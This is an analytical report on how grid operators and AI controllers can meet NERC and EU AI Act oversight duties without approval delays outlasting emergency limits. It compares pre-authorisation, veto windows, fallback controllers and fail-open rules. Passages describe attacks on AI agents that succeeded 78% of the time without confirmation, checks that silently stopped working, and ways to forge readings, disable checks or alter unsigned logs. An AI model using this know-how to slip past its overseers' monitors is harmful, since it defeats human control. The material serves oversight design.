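NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator (the company, not the person at the desk) to act, either directly or by instructing others, to keep its part of the grid reliable. Power plants and distribution companies must obey its instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The duty to act does not depend on a second opinion or a written reason. A companion standard, IRO-001, gives reliability coordinators similar power over transmission operators. If the New York dispatcher of 1977 phrased his calls as instructions today, Con Edison would be legally required to comply.

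The standard also sets a deadline for the most dangerous limits, those whose breach could cause instability or a cascade. Each has a time, T_v, which is the longest the company may continuously exceed the limit. NERC's glossary caps T_v at 30 minutes. Time spent seeking approval counts toward T_v. If T_v is 30 minutes, software needs one minute to find a remedy, the generators need 20 minutes to change their output, and the company detects the breach at once, then C + A + E ≤ B leaves nine minutes for audit latency. A company whose internal approvals take 15 minutes would exceed T_v by six minutes and violate the standard.

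When a less critical limit is breached, the company has to start its plan for correcting the breach, but the standard sets no deadline for finishing it. The company also has to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A company that did only the minimum could face a new overload with an assessment almost half an hour old.

If two companies have different values for the same limit, operators must use the stricter one, so they don't have to find out which is correct before acting. As a result, they occasionally act when they don't need to, because the looser value was right.

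A transmission operator must also help another operator that asks, but only if the requesting operator has already carried out its own comparable emergency procedures. A similar rule in the New York pool delayed help from Long Island in 1977. The condition is fair, since otherwise a company could spare its own customers by blacking out its neighbor's. But it delays the neighbor's help until the company in trouble has made its slowest decision.

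Europe relies less on fixed times than North America. A 2017 EU regulation on system operation suspends the N-1 criterion for as long as an operator needs to prepare and carry out a remedy, whereas North American operators have 30 minutes. It also requires operators to jointly assess any remedy that affects a neighbor's grid before using it. For manual load shedding, however, the EU's 2017 emergency code requires distribution companies to disconnect the amount they are told to without undue delay. The transmission operator then has 30 days to explain its reasons and the effects to the regulator.

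Under North American standards, too, most approval happens well before the event. A company's emergency plan must include manual load shedding that operators can carry out fast enough to deal with the emergency, and the reliability coordinator reviews the plan in advance. The coordinator also reviews automatic schemes that trip generators or cut load under predetermined conditions. The owner of such a scheme has 120 days after each operation to analyze what happened. If an AI agent improvised its plans, the reviewers would have no predetermined conditions to examine.

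### Repeating an instruction aloud

The clearest example of audit latency in the North American rules is the check on spoken instructions. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, or COM-002-4, applies when one person gives another an oral instruction in an emergency. The receiver must either repeat the instruction, not necessarily word for word, and get confirmation, or ask to hear it again. The issuer must confirm a correct repetition and reissue the instruction after a wrong one. If nobody answers, the issuer must take "an alternative action".

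If repeating and confirming an instruction takes eight seconds, it uses less than 3% of a five-minute emergency rating. Doing this with ten distribution companies one after another would add 80 seconds. The standard lets the operator instruct all ten in a single call and confirm that at least one received the message. This saves more than a minute, but some of the other nine may miss the message.

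According to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2012), a council of grid operators asked in 2009 whether an earlier version of the requirement covered routine instructions or only emergencies. When NERC (2013) collected comments on a new draft, one respondent called it a "zero tolerance" standard and warned that labeling an instruction and having it repeated could "further exacerbate a tenuous operating condition". The drafters disagreed, and a later draft, NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2014), lists shorter response times as one purpose of standard wording.

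Both could be right, because repetition always takes a few seconds, while a misunderstanding can waste minutes. If repetition takes eight seconds and a misunderstanding wastes four minutes, repetition saves time on average when it prevents more than one misunderstanding per 30 instructions. But it checks only the words of the instruction. In 1977 the New York operator and the pool's dispatcher had different beliefs about which lines were open, and they could have repeated each other's sentences without discovering the difference.

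NERC partly accommodated the objections. According to its *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*, the same protocol applies at all times and nobody has to label an instruction as an emergency one, but enforcement depends on whether there is an emergency. Normally, a company has to train its staff and assess once a year how well they follow the protocol. In an emergency, a single missed repetition is a violation, and its severity rises from moderate to severe if a cascade results. FERC approved this arrangement in a 2015 order, *Communications Reliability Standards*. Enforcement is therefore strictest when operators have the least time and a misheard instruction would do the most harm.

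These requirements apply only to spoken instructions, so they don't cover an operator who sheds load from the control-room console or software that sends a command to a breaker. An AI that acts directly would therefore skip this step, but the step would still apply if an AI advised an operator who then telephoned a substation.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Four of its articles on high-risk systems are directly relevant to audit latency.

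Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. It does not require a system to finish writing a log entry before it acts, so a provider can avoid that delay by logging in parallel with the action. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

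The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remember that people tend to over-rely on such systems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article contains no provision on approving each action of a grid controller.

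The EU AI Act contains one strict approval rule, for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers wrote this rule to prevent a very different harm from those a grid company would address by requiring two signatures on every switching plan.

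The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but lets them decide how to organize it. Deployers must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect must also request outside authorization, either beforehand or up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data. Late approval works here because deleting the data undoes much of the harm, whereas most of the harm from a blackout can't be undone.

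The table sorts the main duties by when they fall.

| Rule | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | Monitor the grid and assess it at least every 30 minutes | Act; correct breaches of critical limits within T_v | Tell the reliability coordinator what was done; keep logs or recordings as proof |
| COM-002-4 | Write a protocol and train staff | Repeat and confirm spoken instructions | Review compliance every year; keep voice recordings for at least 90 days |
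| EU emergency code, manual load shedding | Prepare a procedure | Disconnect without undue delay | Report to the regulator within 30 days |
| AI Act, records | Build in automatic logging | Log events | Keep logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, oversight | Choose and train overseers; build in a way to stop the system | Monitor; override or stop if necessary | Report serious incidents immediately |
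| AI Act, remote biometric identification only | Two people verify each match before anyone acts on it | As for other high-risk systems | As for other high-risk systems |

As of December 2026, the AI Act requirements in this table do not yet bind grid companies. The duties for AI in critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the law clarifies a grace period for some existing systems. The amendments did not change Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. A European grid company that already makes its control-room AI wait for approval is preparing for the Act, following another rule or choosing to be careful.

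### Which control-room AI counts as high-risk

The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for efficiency, convenience or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. A program that sheds load by itself would very probably qualify, since its purpose is to prevent a wider blackout and a malfunction could cut power to hospitals.

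Advisory systems are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines. In these examples, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies so that an operator can check them. Much control-room software would fit both descriptions.

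The page also excludes a system that warns the control center of a coming outage and leaves the operator to switch loads. One stated reason is that the system does not act by itself but adds to the operator's options. A company could conclude that the cheapest way to comply is to keep a person between the AI and the breaker, because the high-risk duties might then not apply. The law would then lead to an approval step that it does not require, which would add to audit latency in every emergency.

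That conclusion may be wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that supplies general information can qualify, but one that gives a specific recommendation on the case cannot, because it plays a decisive role. An AI that tells the operator to cut 100 megawatts in one district is giving a specific recommendation. The exemption is a separate test from the definition of a safety component, so the drafts don't settle the question, but they suggest that a nominal human click would be a weak defense. The amending law also leaves this category to national authorities, even where the EU's AI Office would otherwise have sole charge, so a grid company may get different answers in different countries.

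### Whether oversight duties assume a human pace

Yazdinejad and colleagues, who coined the term "governance latency gap", argue that regulation, liability law and voluntary AI frameworks all assume a person who observes an incident, weighs the options and authorizes a response. These frameworks include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the OECD's AI principles. If software isolates a substation within milliseconds, regulators who later ask who made the decision may find that nobody did. Transparency requirements are also a problem at this speed, because nobody can follow the software's reasoning as it happens and investigators have to reconstruct it from logs.

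The wording of Article 14 fits the opposite view better. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can build some of it in before selling the system. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". Deciding whether to intervene implies that the machine would otherwise carry on, as it does in veto mode. On this reading, a company could set limits in advance, train people to watch the system and give them a way to stop it.

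The critics are right that nobody can override load shedding that takes a few tenths of a second. An overseer can reconnect the customers afterwards or stop the system from doing it again, and that may be enough, given the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The stop function also raises a practical problem, because it must halt the system "in a safe state". If an overseer stops a controller after it opens one line but before it reduces generation to match, the remaining lines stay overloaded. The provider would have to work out a safe stopping point for every stage of every sequence, which is difficult when the agent composes its own plans.

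No regulator has yet had to decide how Article 14 applies to a grid controller, because the duty is not yet in force. The amending law gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Testing compliance will also be hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments on the overseers, which take far more resources. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, one participant predicts that companies will have AI agents record the context of each decision and each opportunity to intervene. Keeping these records would add little delay.

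Official guidance does not fill the gap. Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes.) The introduction to CISA's web version lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI. In its summary of the oversight advice, *Joint Guidance*, New Zealand's NCSC says companies should set up mechanisms for safe operation, keep the systems transparent and include AI in their incident plans. The agencies encourage companies to follow these principles but do not require it. NERC has also issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarizes, but a white paper is not an enforceable standard.

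### Why companies may check more than they must

A company unsure what a regulator will accept has a reason to choose the safeguard that is easiest to prove. A signed approval is easy to document, whereas showing that limits set two years ago were adequate requires an expert to argue the case. The harm from waiting for a signature is also easy to miss during routine work. If a company handles 1,000 ordinary switching plans for every emergency, a three-minute approval will seem harmless on all of them, and the emergency in which the delay does harm may be years away.

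Compliance advice can add to the legal requirements. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells companies that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. It says they should be able to show a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, how a problem escalates, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Article 26 contains no such list. The advice is sensible, and a company can prepare nearly all of this evidence in advance. It delays actions only if someone turns "named reviewer" into a rule that the reviewer must sign every action.

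There is little direct evidence that fear of liability slows grid operators. The 2013 comment on repeated instructions shows that at least one respondent worried about strict enforcement, but not that anyone acted late because of it. The better evidence comes from medicine. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in US states that limited malpractice liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reported that inpatient spending in US military hospitals was about 5% lower for active-duty patients, who could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. Both results suggest that doctors order some tests to protect themselves. But neither study measured delay, and a doctor ordering an extra scan is rarely under the time pressure of an operator whose line is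 about to trip. The studies support the idea that liability leads to unnecessary checking, but they don't show how much of it happens in a control room.

To address this risk, the 2003 blackout task force recommended in its 2004 final report that lawmakers and regulators protect operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted lawmakers and regulators to affirm publicly that such load shedding is not a sign of operator failure. Because of the condition about guidelines, the protection would cover pre-authorised actions but not reckless ones.

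The protection that followed is patchy. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards mandatory but did not include a general immunity for load shedding. NERC had a separate standard on operators' responsibility and authority, PER-001, which a later NERC filing lists for retirement along with an older version of TOP-001. The current TOP-001 puts the duty to act on the company and mentions individual operators' authority only for approving planned outages of monitoring, control and communication equipment. Many utilities' terms of service limit their liability for outages to gross negligence, which protects the company's money but doesn't stop a manager from blaming the operator who shed the load.

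Waiting carries legal risk too. In 1981, New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding, in a grocery chain's lawsuit, that Con Edison had been grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout. A company that thinks only about lawsuits therefore has reason to fear both cutting power needlessly and failing to cut it when necessary. An individual operator may fear a needless cut more, because it is easier to blame on one person than a cascade with many causes.

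Fear of lawsuits does not always stop grid operators from acting. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT ordered Texas utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand when, by its own account, the grid was less than five minutes from collapse. Customers sued, and in 2023, more than two years after the order, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT had sovereign immunity.

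## Designs that keep accountability without holding up the action

Few laws require a grid company to collect approvals in the middle of an emergency, so the company can largely choose when its checks take place. In the hypothetical case of two lines into a city, the five steps before the action took 320 seconds, but the surviving line could last only 300. The table shows how much of that audit latency would remain under seven other designs, each used alone.

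| Design | Change in the hypothetical case | Audit latency left |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised action | No three-minute approval | 140 seconds |
| Evidence gathered in advance | No wait for the second measurements or the simulation | 230 seconds |
| Parallel log | The system writes the log entry while the breakers open | 310 seconds |
| Veto window | 60 seconds to object instead of three minutes to approve | 200 seconds |
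| Graded checks | No written reason or approval for a small, reversible cut | 100 seconds |
| Simple controller in reserve | It takes over after 220 seconds if nothing has happened | 220 seconds at most |
| After-action review | The operator writes the reason and the log entry afterwards | 270 seconds |

Of these designs, only the parallel log would still have been too late. Each design gives up some control or accountability. Most of the examples below come from 2026 papers on software that authorises the actions of AI agents. They were mostly meant for business computing, so the results are only indirect evidence about power grids.

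### Approving limits in advance

To pre-authorise an action, a company has to write down when software may act and how far it may go. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, calls this written permission a "capability envelope". It lists the permitted kinds of action, the equipment and a quota, and it expires quickly. A central service decides on the envelope and a separate one signs it. A small program next to the equipment then checks each action against the envelope without contacting either service, so the permission still works when they are down. No local component can issue, renew or extend an envelope.

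For load shedding, an envelope might let a controller disconnect up to 150 megawatts from listed districts when a line exceeds its emergency rating, with a limit of 300 megawatts in an hour. This removes the approval delay, but nobody decides whether a particular cut is sensible at the time. Goujon attributes the action to the people who signed the policy, though they can answer only for the limits. In Racioppi's *Mandato* (2026), a responsible person similarly signs every permission and marks it as automatic, needing confirmation or forbidden. The record then shows who let a class of action run unattended. If one agent delegates to another, the permission can only become narrower.

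An approval can also become outdated. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the facts behind it, cancels the approval if those facts change, and checks again just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked an approval, so it was bound to miss all 15. The replay therefore does not show that this method is better than others that recheck.

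A system can also save a decision and reuse it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives identical requests the same stored decision. In a test with a million copies of one request, the system never carried out the action twice. That would help if an agent resent a load-shedding command because the reply got lost. A stored decision can become outdated, so *Faramesh* links each one to a digital fingerprint of the system's state and rejects it if the state has changed. Grid measurements change with every scan, so a decision tied to all of them would expire within seconds. For a grid, the fingerprint would have to cover only what the decision depends on, such as which lines are in service and whether a flow is within a stated range.

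The best practical support for pre-authorisation is still the long record of relays and automatic load shedding, which have fixed triggers.

### Gathering the evidence early

A control room can simulate the loss of each important line every minute, work out which districts to disconnect in each case, and store the plans. When a line fails, the controller looks up the plan, checks its age and confirms that the other lines are still as the simulation assumed. Software can also compare the meters at both ends of each line all day and flag faulty ones before an alarm, so that a lookup replaces 90 seconds of checking.

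The record will show the grid as it was shortly before the event, not at the moment of action. Setting a maximum age for the information limits the difference. Goujon's sample policy, for a change in a shop's prices, excludes information that is 60 seconds old or more. It also lets evidence from independent components support a permission, while an agent's own statements about its plan or reasons can only restrict one. Under that rule, a controller would need readings from meters it did not control to get permission to cut power, however persuasively it explained why a line was overloaded.

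Nobody has a general method for choosing a plan's maximum age. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of action checks for robots and vehicles, lists as an open question how a system can tell whether its picture of the world is reliable enough for a specific action. A plan may stay valid for an hour on a calm night but be wrong after ten seconds in a cascade. It should therefore expire when it reaches its maximum age or when a nearby line opens. Many plans would expire at once in a cascade, so the controller needs something simpler to fall back on.

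Continuous checking can also stop without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a verification program in their own system that verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. It treated the absence of errors as proof that it was working. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when their alarms failed silently. A safer monitor would display the time of its last successful check and treat a missing check as a fault.

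The vehicle tests by Nikou and colleagues are the closest measurements of this design.

### What a crash can erase

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an authorisation service that makes an agent wait about 53 milliseconds for its checks. The service returns its decision before it writes the log entry, so the agent doesn't wait the further 9 milliseconds that writing takes. If the computer crashes after the decision is returned but before the entry is written, the action may go ahead with no record of who or what authorised it.

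Saving and signing the entry first avoids this gap, but the delay can be much longer than a single signature takes. In a tamper-evident log, each entry depends on the one before, so the system has to sign them in order. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that requests then queue, which delays the slowest ones most. If each signature takes 10 milliseconds and 200 requests arrive together, the last one waits two seconds.

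Oswal and Cadeddu propose saving the entry in storage that survives a crash, letting the action proceed, and signing the entry soon afterwards. Until the entry is signed, someone with access to the storage could alter it without leaving a trace, so they treat the change as a security decision rather than a way to improve performance. Mandato has a similar gap because an outside service timestamps its log only periodically. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp.

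Goujon also requires the system to save the entry before it passes on the command, and to block the action if the save fails. On a grid, a full disk could then prevent load shedding. A company could reduce that risk by writing to two separate devices and acting as soon as either one confirms the save.

Fatmi measured a median of 0.71 milliseconds for recording a decision and a 95th percentile of 3.18 milliseconds. That is too slow for the most urgent protection commands, but relays and meters normally record the breaker's movement, so a crash before the decision is recorded would mainly lose the reason for the action.

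The contents of a log also matter. In tests for *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), which proposes proof-based permissions for AI agents, auditors could reconstruct how the system had authorised 9,991 events without matching records by hand, compared with only 2,300 when they used standard audit logs.

### Acting unless someone objects

A controller in veto mode could show its plan and evidence next to a countdown, and let the operator approve early. The company gives up a clear record that someone agreed, because an operator who doesn't respond may agree with the plan, be away or have too many other alarms to handle. A button marked "seen" would at least show whether the operator had read the plan.

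Operators also have to veto accurately. In the original load-shedding example, where 10% of alarms are real, an alarm that the check has confirmed has a 69% chance of being real. Since a missed action does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the veto reduces expected harm only if operators block false cuts at more than 44 times the rate they block needed ones. Operators who stopped 40% of false cuts would do more harm than good if they also stopped more than 0.9% of needed cuts. If both errors did equal harm, the required ratio would be only 2.2, so a veto is most useful for actions that would do serious damage if they were wrong.

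People can also misunderstand what the system will do if they don't intervene, as the commander of the Patriot launchers did in April 2003. A control room should show in plain words what will happen when the countdown ends. Supervised air defences have used vetoes for many years, but none of the agent papers reports a test of a timed veto with real operators.

### More checking for larger and less reversible actions

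A company can choose a procedure for each action based on the time available, how easily operators can reverse the action, and how much harm it could do. A small cut that operators can reverse within the hour might go ahead automatically, a larger one might have a veto window, and switching that could damage a transformer might need approval.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for an AI agent that uses a web browser. The agent can read and navigate freely, but needs confirmation before consequential steps such as sending a payment. If the user's instructions named the recipient and amount, the user can confirm with a single tap. Otherwise the card shows a warning and makes "Deny" the default. The program takes the details from the pending action, not from the web page's labels or the AI's summary, and compares them again as the action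 leaves the browser.

The researchers tested the card with several AI models on 24 scenarios, 13 of which were attacks. The table gives their combined results.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

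A confirmation based on misleading information barely helped, so a grid operator should see which breakers the command will open and how many megawatts they carry, rather than the agent's description of its plan. In the test, however, a program played the human and denied every action that came with a warning. The 0% shows that the card gave the right warnings, but not whether busy people would heed them. The card hardly reduced the number of confirmations because every legitimate task in the test included a consequential step, so the test cannot show how much time grading would save in routine work or how much it would reduce approval fatigue.

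Fewer people see small actions under grading, so the company also needs a limit on their total. A scheme that ignores time can also delay urgent actions, because it sends the largest emergency cut to the slowest check. Goujon's design allows up to five minutes when a plan needs a person's decision, which is as long as many overloaded lines can last.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, a form of what engineers now call runtime assurance. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, thoroughly verified controller as a backup. When necessary, a monitor switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers have to verify the backup and the monitor, but not the complex controller.

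For an overloaded line, the simple controller could disconnect a fixed list of districts. If that takes 20 seconds, the monitor checks every 10 seconds, and the company wants 50 seconds in reserve, the handover must begin 80 seconds before the line reaches its limit. If the line would reach its limit in five minutes, an AI agent and its operator have 220 seconds to find and discuss a better response. The design keeps their checks from using up the time needed to disconnect the districts, though it does not make the checks faster.

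A fixed load-shedding list may black out more customers than necessary. The fallback can also be wrong for the situation, since load shedding does not correct high voltage like that in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A monitor that reads the same faulty meter as the AI agent would not help either.

The best support for these designs comes from aviation. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software has a simpler backup based on the 747's. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it. The system has saved at least ten pilots. But the recovery maneuver is obvious for an aircraft heading for the ground, while a failing grid may need a different response each time.

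### A review that can change something

After an automatic action, the system would preserve its records, and someone outside the control room would have until a fixed date to compare the evidence, the limits and the result. The reviewer would need the power to change the limits, order repairs or training, or suspend the controller's permission to act automatically.

Companies may postpone reviews or ignore their findings. A company could guard against this by letting the controller's permission to act expire if nobody finishes the review within, for example, 30 days. Reviewers should also examine a sample of alarms on which the controller did nothing, so that they catch missed actions as well as false ones.

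Some of the agent papers propose ways to make reviews harder to fake. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers check an exported log with a separate program, so they don't have to trust the company that produced it. Goujon has an auditor look every quarter for checks that never refuse anything, since a refusal rate of zero may mean the check is only for show. In Mandato, a responsible person can approve a refused action afterwards, but the system adds that decision to the log without changing the original entry.

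Aviation and nuclear power rely heavily on reviews after the action. Their safety records cannot be used to separate the effect of these reviews from that of better training and equipment, so the evidence for this design is mostly indirect.

### Measured delays and design targets

Some figures in the agent papers are goals rather than measurements. For example, Goujon sets a limit of 500 milliseconds for authorising an action: 80 to confirm the responsible person's identity, 120 to apply the rules, 150 to look for unusual behavior, 80 to issue the permission, and 70 for the final check, network delay and logging. The system refuses any action that takes longer to authorise. Nobody has measured these times, and they leave out the time the AI spends reasoning.

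*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), also in the table, proposes placing the checks next to the agent and working out some permissions in advance.

| Design | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fatmi | 2.2 milliseconds at the median, 9.6 at the 95th percentile | Measured on one developer's computer |
| *Before the Tool Call* | About 53 milliseconds, without the log | Approximate breakdown of a cloud service |
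| *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* | 53 milliseconds at the median, 171 at the 99th percentile | Measured in a test |
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* | Less than 1 millisecond for the rules | Estimate |
| Goujon | 500 milliseconds at the 95th percentile | Target |
| Racioppi | At most 5% of the time a typical action takes, at the 95th percentile | Target |
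| Oswal and Cadeddu | No figure | Private pilots |
| Irshad and colleagues | "Negligible", apart from the person's decision time | Argued from the design |

None of these figures includes a real person's decision. In Fatmi's simulated workload, approvals typically arrived after about 50 milliseconds, much faster than anyone could read a request. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Those results would probably be more useful to a grid company than another measurement of the software.

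### When the check itself is down

Oswal and Cadeddu want a system to fail closed. They argue that a check which lets everything through when it breaks protects people only while nothing is wrong. An attacker could also disable the check to get an action through. They accept that if the checking layer goes down, every agent that depends on it stops, and conclude that the layer has to be as reliable as the most important thing it controls. That standard is demanding, since Goujon's availability target for one essential service, 99.95% a month, still permits about 22 minutes of downtime, which may coincide with an emergency that damages computers or communications.

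On June 12, 2025, a new rule with blank fields crashed the software that checks authorisation and quotas for requests to Google Cloud. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the rule spread worldwide within seconds. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes but took 40 minutes to finish switching off the faulty part. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, partly because the restarting checkers overloaded a database. The outage also disabled Google's customer status page, so the first notice took about an hour to appear. Google promised to redesign the software to fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails.

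Google Cloud did not promise this after a similar failure on February 27, 2026. A settings change reduced the capacity of a safety filter for Google's Gemini models, and customers received errors for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) listed better validation and alerts as remedies. A plausible reason is that letting a request exceed its quota does little harm, whereas an unfiltered answer could be dangerous.

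*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking a high-risk action if the check takes too long, while a lower-risk one may proceed if the system logs it and alerts someone. Goujon likewise lets capability envelopes cover only actions of low or moderate importance. Both rules are based on the harm an action could cause and don't account for the harm from waiting. Emergency load shedding would probably count as high-risk, so it would be blocked if the check were down, even if the whole region were about to lose power.

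The earlier loss figures support a more balanced rule. Acting without the check and doing nothing have the same expected loss when the chance of a real overload is 4.8%, so the controller should act (fail open) above that probability and do nothing (fail closed) below it. However, an attacker who can forge an overload and disable the check could push the true probability below 4.8%, and the controller usually won't know why the check is down.

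A small pre-approved cut avoids much of the dispute. If it does only 30% as much harm when nothing is wrong but still saves the line, the break-even probability falls to 1.5%. The company could then let that one action fail open while everything else fails closed.

### Five minutes, then 20 seconds

Suppose a line can carry an overload for five minutes, and an AI agent proposes which districts to disconnect. The table divides up those five minutes, then does the same for a line that can last only 20 seconds. The figures are illustrative, and a company would replace them with the slowest times it measured on its own equipment.

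| Step | Five-minute limit | 20-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the overload | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Checking the evidence and the plan | 35 seconds | 1 second |
| Veto window | 150 seconds | None |
| Final check before switching | 5 seconds | Part of the first check |
| Switching | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Margin | 80 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Total | 300 seconds | 20 seconds |

When it has five minutes to act, the controller waits for two control-room scans to show the overload. It then checks the reading against the meter at the other end of the line while a simulation tests the plan, and saves a log entry. The operator has two and a half minutes to study the evidence and see which breakers will open. If nobody objects, the controller takes one more reading, checks that the command still matches what the operator saw, and disconnects the districts. The disconnection happens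 by 220 seconds even if the operator is absent.

The margin leaves time for a second attempt. If the flow has not fallen within 10 seconds, the simple controller disconnects its fixed list of districts, which takes another 20 seconds. That leaves 50 seconds in case the overload began before anyone detected it or the weather is hotter than was assumed in the rating.

With a 20-second limit, removing the veto window isn't enough, because the other steps would still take 70 seconds. Almost every check has to move:

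- A device at the substation measures the line many times a second, so the controller doesn't wait for control-room scans.
- The simulation runs every minute before any event, and the controller only checks that the stored plan is recent and that the same lines are in service.
- Software compares the meters continuously and disables the scheme if they disagree.
- Managers approve the districts and the maximum cut months ahead, and exclude hospitals.
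- The operator can switch the scheme off before an event, for example during maintenance, and reconnect customers after one.
- The signature on the log and the written explanation come afterwards.

The 12-second margin should not be used as a veto window. The controller needs about two seconds to detect whether the cut worked and five for a second cut, which leaves five seconds, barely enough for an operator to read the alarm. The faster design will also make more false cuts because it acts on less evidence, so its maximum cut should be smaller.

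### How to test a design

Tests should cover the busiest moments. A company could replay the alarms from a severe storm, when hundreds arrive within seconds, and time each response from the first measurement to the opening of the breaker. The slowest responses matter more than the median. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, one decision in a hundred took more than three times as long as the median, and that test did not simulate a cascade.

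The number of trials limits what such a test can establish. Goujon calls for at least 1,000 runs of each scenario. If none of the 1,000 responses is late, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a late response.

Drills should include an absent approver, a dead telephone line and a failed authorisation service, and should preferably be unannounced. They should test whether the default action happens on time and whether the operators expected it. In Fatmi's tests, the system refused or postponed all 200 actions when the check timed out or someone had activated the emergency stop. A system meant to fail closed should do this, but in a grid emergency it could mean 200 missed actions.

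A company should count false and missed actions separately and weight them by the harm they do. Suppose 1,000 simulated alarms include 100 real emergencies, and a missed action does 20 times as much harm as a false one. If each false action counts as 1, a cautious design that takes 5 false actions and misses 10 emergencies has a loss of 205. A faster design that takes 40 false actions and misses 2 emergencies has a loss of 80, although it makes almost three times as many errors. The simulation should include alarms caused by stuck meters and forged readings, or the faster design will look better than it is.

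The controller can then run alongside the real control room without being able to switch anything. Engineers can compare its proposals with what the operators did, but they can't see how the grid would have responded to them. They should also test every change to the rules, not only changes to the software. The faulty code behind Google's 2025 outage had caused no trouble during a region-by-region release, because no rule had yet triggered it. Introducing a new load-shedding rule at one substation first would limit the damage from such a mistake.
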